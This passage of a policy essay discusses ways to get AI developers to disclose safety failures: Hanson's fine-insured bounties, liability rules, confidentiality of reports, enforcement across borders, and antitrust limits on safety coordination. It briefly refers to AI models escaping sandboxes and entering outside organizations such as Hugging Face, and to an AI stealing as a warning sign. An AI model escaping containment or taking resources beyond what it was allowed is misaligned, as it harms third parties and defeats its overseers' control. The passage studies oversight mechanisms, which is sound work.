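The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a more radical system, fine-insured bounties. Whoever proves an offense collects the offender's fine, and potential offenders carry insurance to pay it. The essay *Fine insured bounties as AI deterrent* applies the idea to AI development, arguing that new AI capabilities are very hard to develop without anyone suspecting, and that insurance makes even a weak suspicion valuable.

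An insurer that estimated a 2% annual chance of a $1 billion fine would have to charge at least $20 million a year. If a rumor raised its estimate to 5%, the minimum would rise to $50 million. The developer could lower its premium by letting the insurer inspect its sandboxes and logs. Unlike leniency alone, insurance would therefore give an outside company a reason to look for faults that the developer might prefer not to find.

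But a pure bounty leaves little room for leniency. If the authority waives a developer's fine, whoever was about to prove the offense loses the bounty. If the developer can collect its own bounty, it pays the fine to itself, a loophole the essay mentions. The tax-farming objection is also stronger here, because bounty hunters would take the whole fine. And an insured developer might be careless if its insurer can't tell safe practices from unsafe ones.

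Some offenders could not pay such a large fine. Extinction Bounties, a website that promotes the idea, suggests jail for people who have exhausted every other way to pay. It reports that Hanson wants insurance to be mandatory. The site describes its plan, which mainly aims to deter dangerous research, as a deliberately narrow application of Hanson's system. A scheme meant instead to expose hidden failures in research that remains legal would need a list of reportable practices like the one above.

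In *Foom Liability*, Hanson proposes a liability rule for AI that takes account of warning signs, such as an AI stealing from someone other than its owner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about AI, said the rule might help if enforced worldwide. But liability normally requires harm, so a developer whose sandbox leaked without hurting anyone would owe no damages.

All of these proposals would pay informants or make developers liable. Neither Beri and Baker's paper nor the antitrust articles discussed below work out a leniency program for the developers themselves.

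### Lawsuits, secrets and borders

A developer that confesses may give its victims the evidence they need to sue. In the example with a $200 million fine, suppose victims' claims would cost any exposed developer another $100 million. Confessing would cost $150 million, while silence would cost $30 million if rivals also stayed silent and $180 million if one confessed. The developer would confess only if it thought a rival was at least 80% likely to do so. If the law exempted the first developer to confess from these claims, the threshold would fall to about 13%.

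That exemption would be hard on a victim such as Hugging Face, which did nothing wrong. A milder rule would let victims sue but stop them from using the report itself as evidence, much as the FAA generally may not use pilots' reports to NASA against them. Victims could still rely on their own logs, but many would have none, since two of the organizations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed. The law could require a developer to notify its victims and pay for their actual losses, and protect it only from additional damages. California exempts incident reports from public records law, but that alone does not stop a plaintiff from seeking the same facts in court.

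Reports could also reveal trade secrets, such as the amount of reinforcement learning that OpenAI declined to publish. The authority could see such details in confidence and send other developers only a description of the fault and how to check for it. It should not collect working passwords or details of unrepaired software flaws unless it needs them, because a central file of every developer's weaknesses would be an obvious target for thieves.

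Removing a developer's name from a report may not hide who sent it. If there are only six developers, each of the other five knows that the report came from one of five companies, and gossip could soon narrow it down. The authority could send its questions on fixed quarterly dates and ask about several practices at once, so that the timing revealed less. Urgent warnings, such as one about an open internet connection, would have to go out immediately, even if rivals guessed the source.

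A scheme would be harder to enforce against developers outside the jurisdiction. The EU can apply its rules to a foreign company that offers its models in Europe, and it calculates fines from worldwide turnover. But the Commission may struggle to audit a laboratory in China or to collect a fine from a company with few assets in Europe. If only Western developers had to report, customers might mistake the others' silence for a better record. Governments could refuse to buy from any developer that didn't answer the questions, though this would have little effect on developers that don't sell to governments.

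Informants can cross borders more easily than inspectors can. The chips bill would pay people who are not US citizens, and the visas Beri and Baker propose could get an informant out of a country where the company or the government might retaliate. Domestic developers may also try to escape the rules by moving risky tests to a subsidiary or contractor abroad. The questions should therefore cover every test done on a developer's behalf, wherever it takes place.

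### Antitrust: reporting is different from agreeing

Developers have asked for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on safety. A reporting scheme should need much less protection than that cooperation would. The main US law, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, so a company that acts alone does not violate it. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a developer that decides by itself to pause its work therefore raises little concern, and that obeying a binding legal requirement is "plainly not a conspiracy". A developer that reports its own leaky sandbox acts alone, and one that answers mandatory questions obeys the law, so both should be safe from antitrust liability as long as developers do not coordinate what they say.

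A joint pause is much riskier. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn some agreements, including many that limit output, without considering the reasons. Felstead thinks a formal pact to stop developing models could fall into this group. Even if a court did weigh the benefits, it might refuse to count safety. An engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that such bidding would endanger the public, and the US Supreme Court rejected that defense.

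On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind agreed the same day, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports. Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies, alleging antitrust violations and arguing that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

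According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and the complaint cites this as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. If that argument succeeds, lawyers may advise developers not even to ask publicly whether a safety discussion is legal.

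*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to an alleged agreement to restrain competition, not to a company slowing down by itself. A developer that told a regulator about its own failure would not be making such an agreement.

Direct warnings between rivals are harder to classify. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists sharing incidents and near misses among the useful forms of cooperation. It points to a 2015 law that exempts sharing cybersecurity threat information from antitrust liability, but recommends that Congress cover AI risks explicitly. A message telling rivals to check a contractor's internet connection would contain nothing about prices or product plans, so it would be unlikely to harm competition. A message that also revealed the release date of the sender's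 next model would be riskier.

Several developers already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) found very few public details of how they share it. An authority that passed on the warnings could remove sensitive details and reach developers outside the group.

A broad exemption looks unlikely. Developers have asked Congress and federal regulators for one, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As that headline indicates, the administration thinks they want to keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubts the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also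 opposes the request, which its summary calls "a ruse".

Developers may not need an antitrust exemption. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves them more room to work together than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but welcomed official guidance. Several mentioned business review letters, in which the Justice Department comments in advance on a company's plans. Such a letter could clarify whether developers may work together on the list of reportable practices. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Developers could therefore suggest entries, but the authority should write the list.
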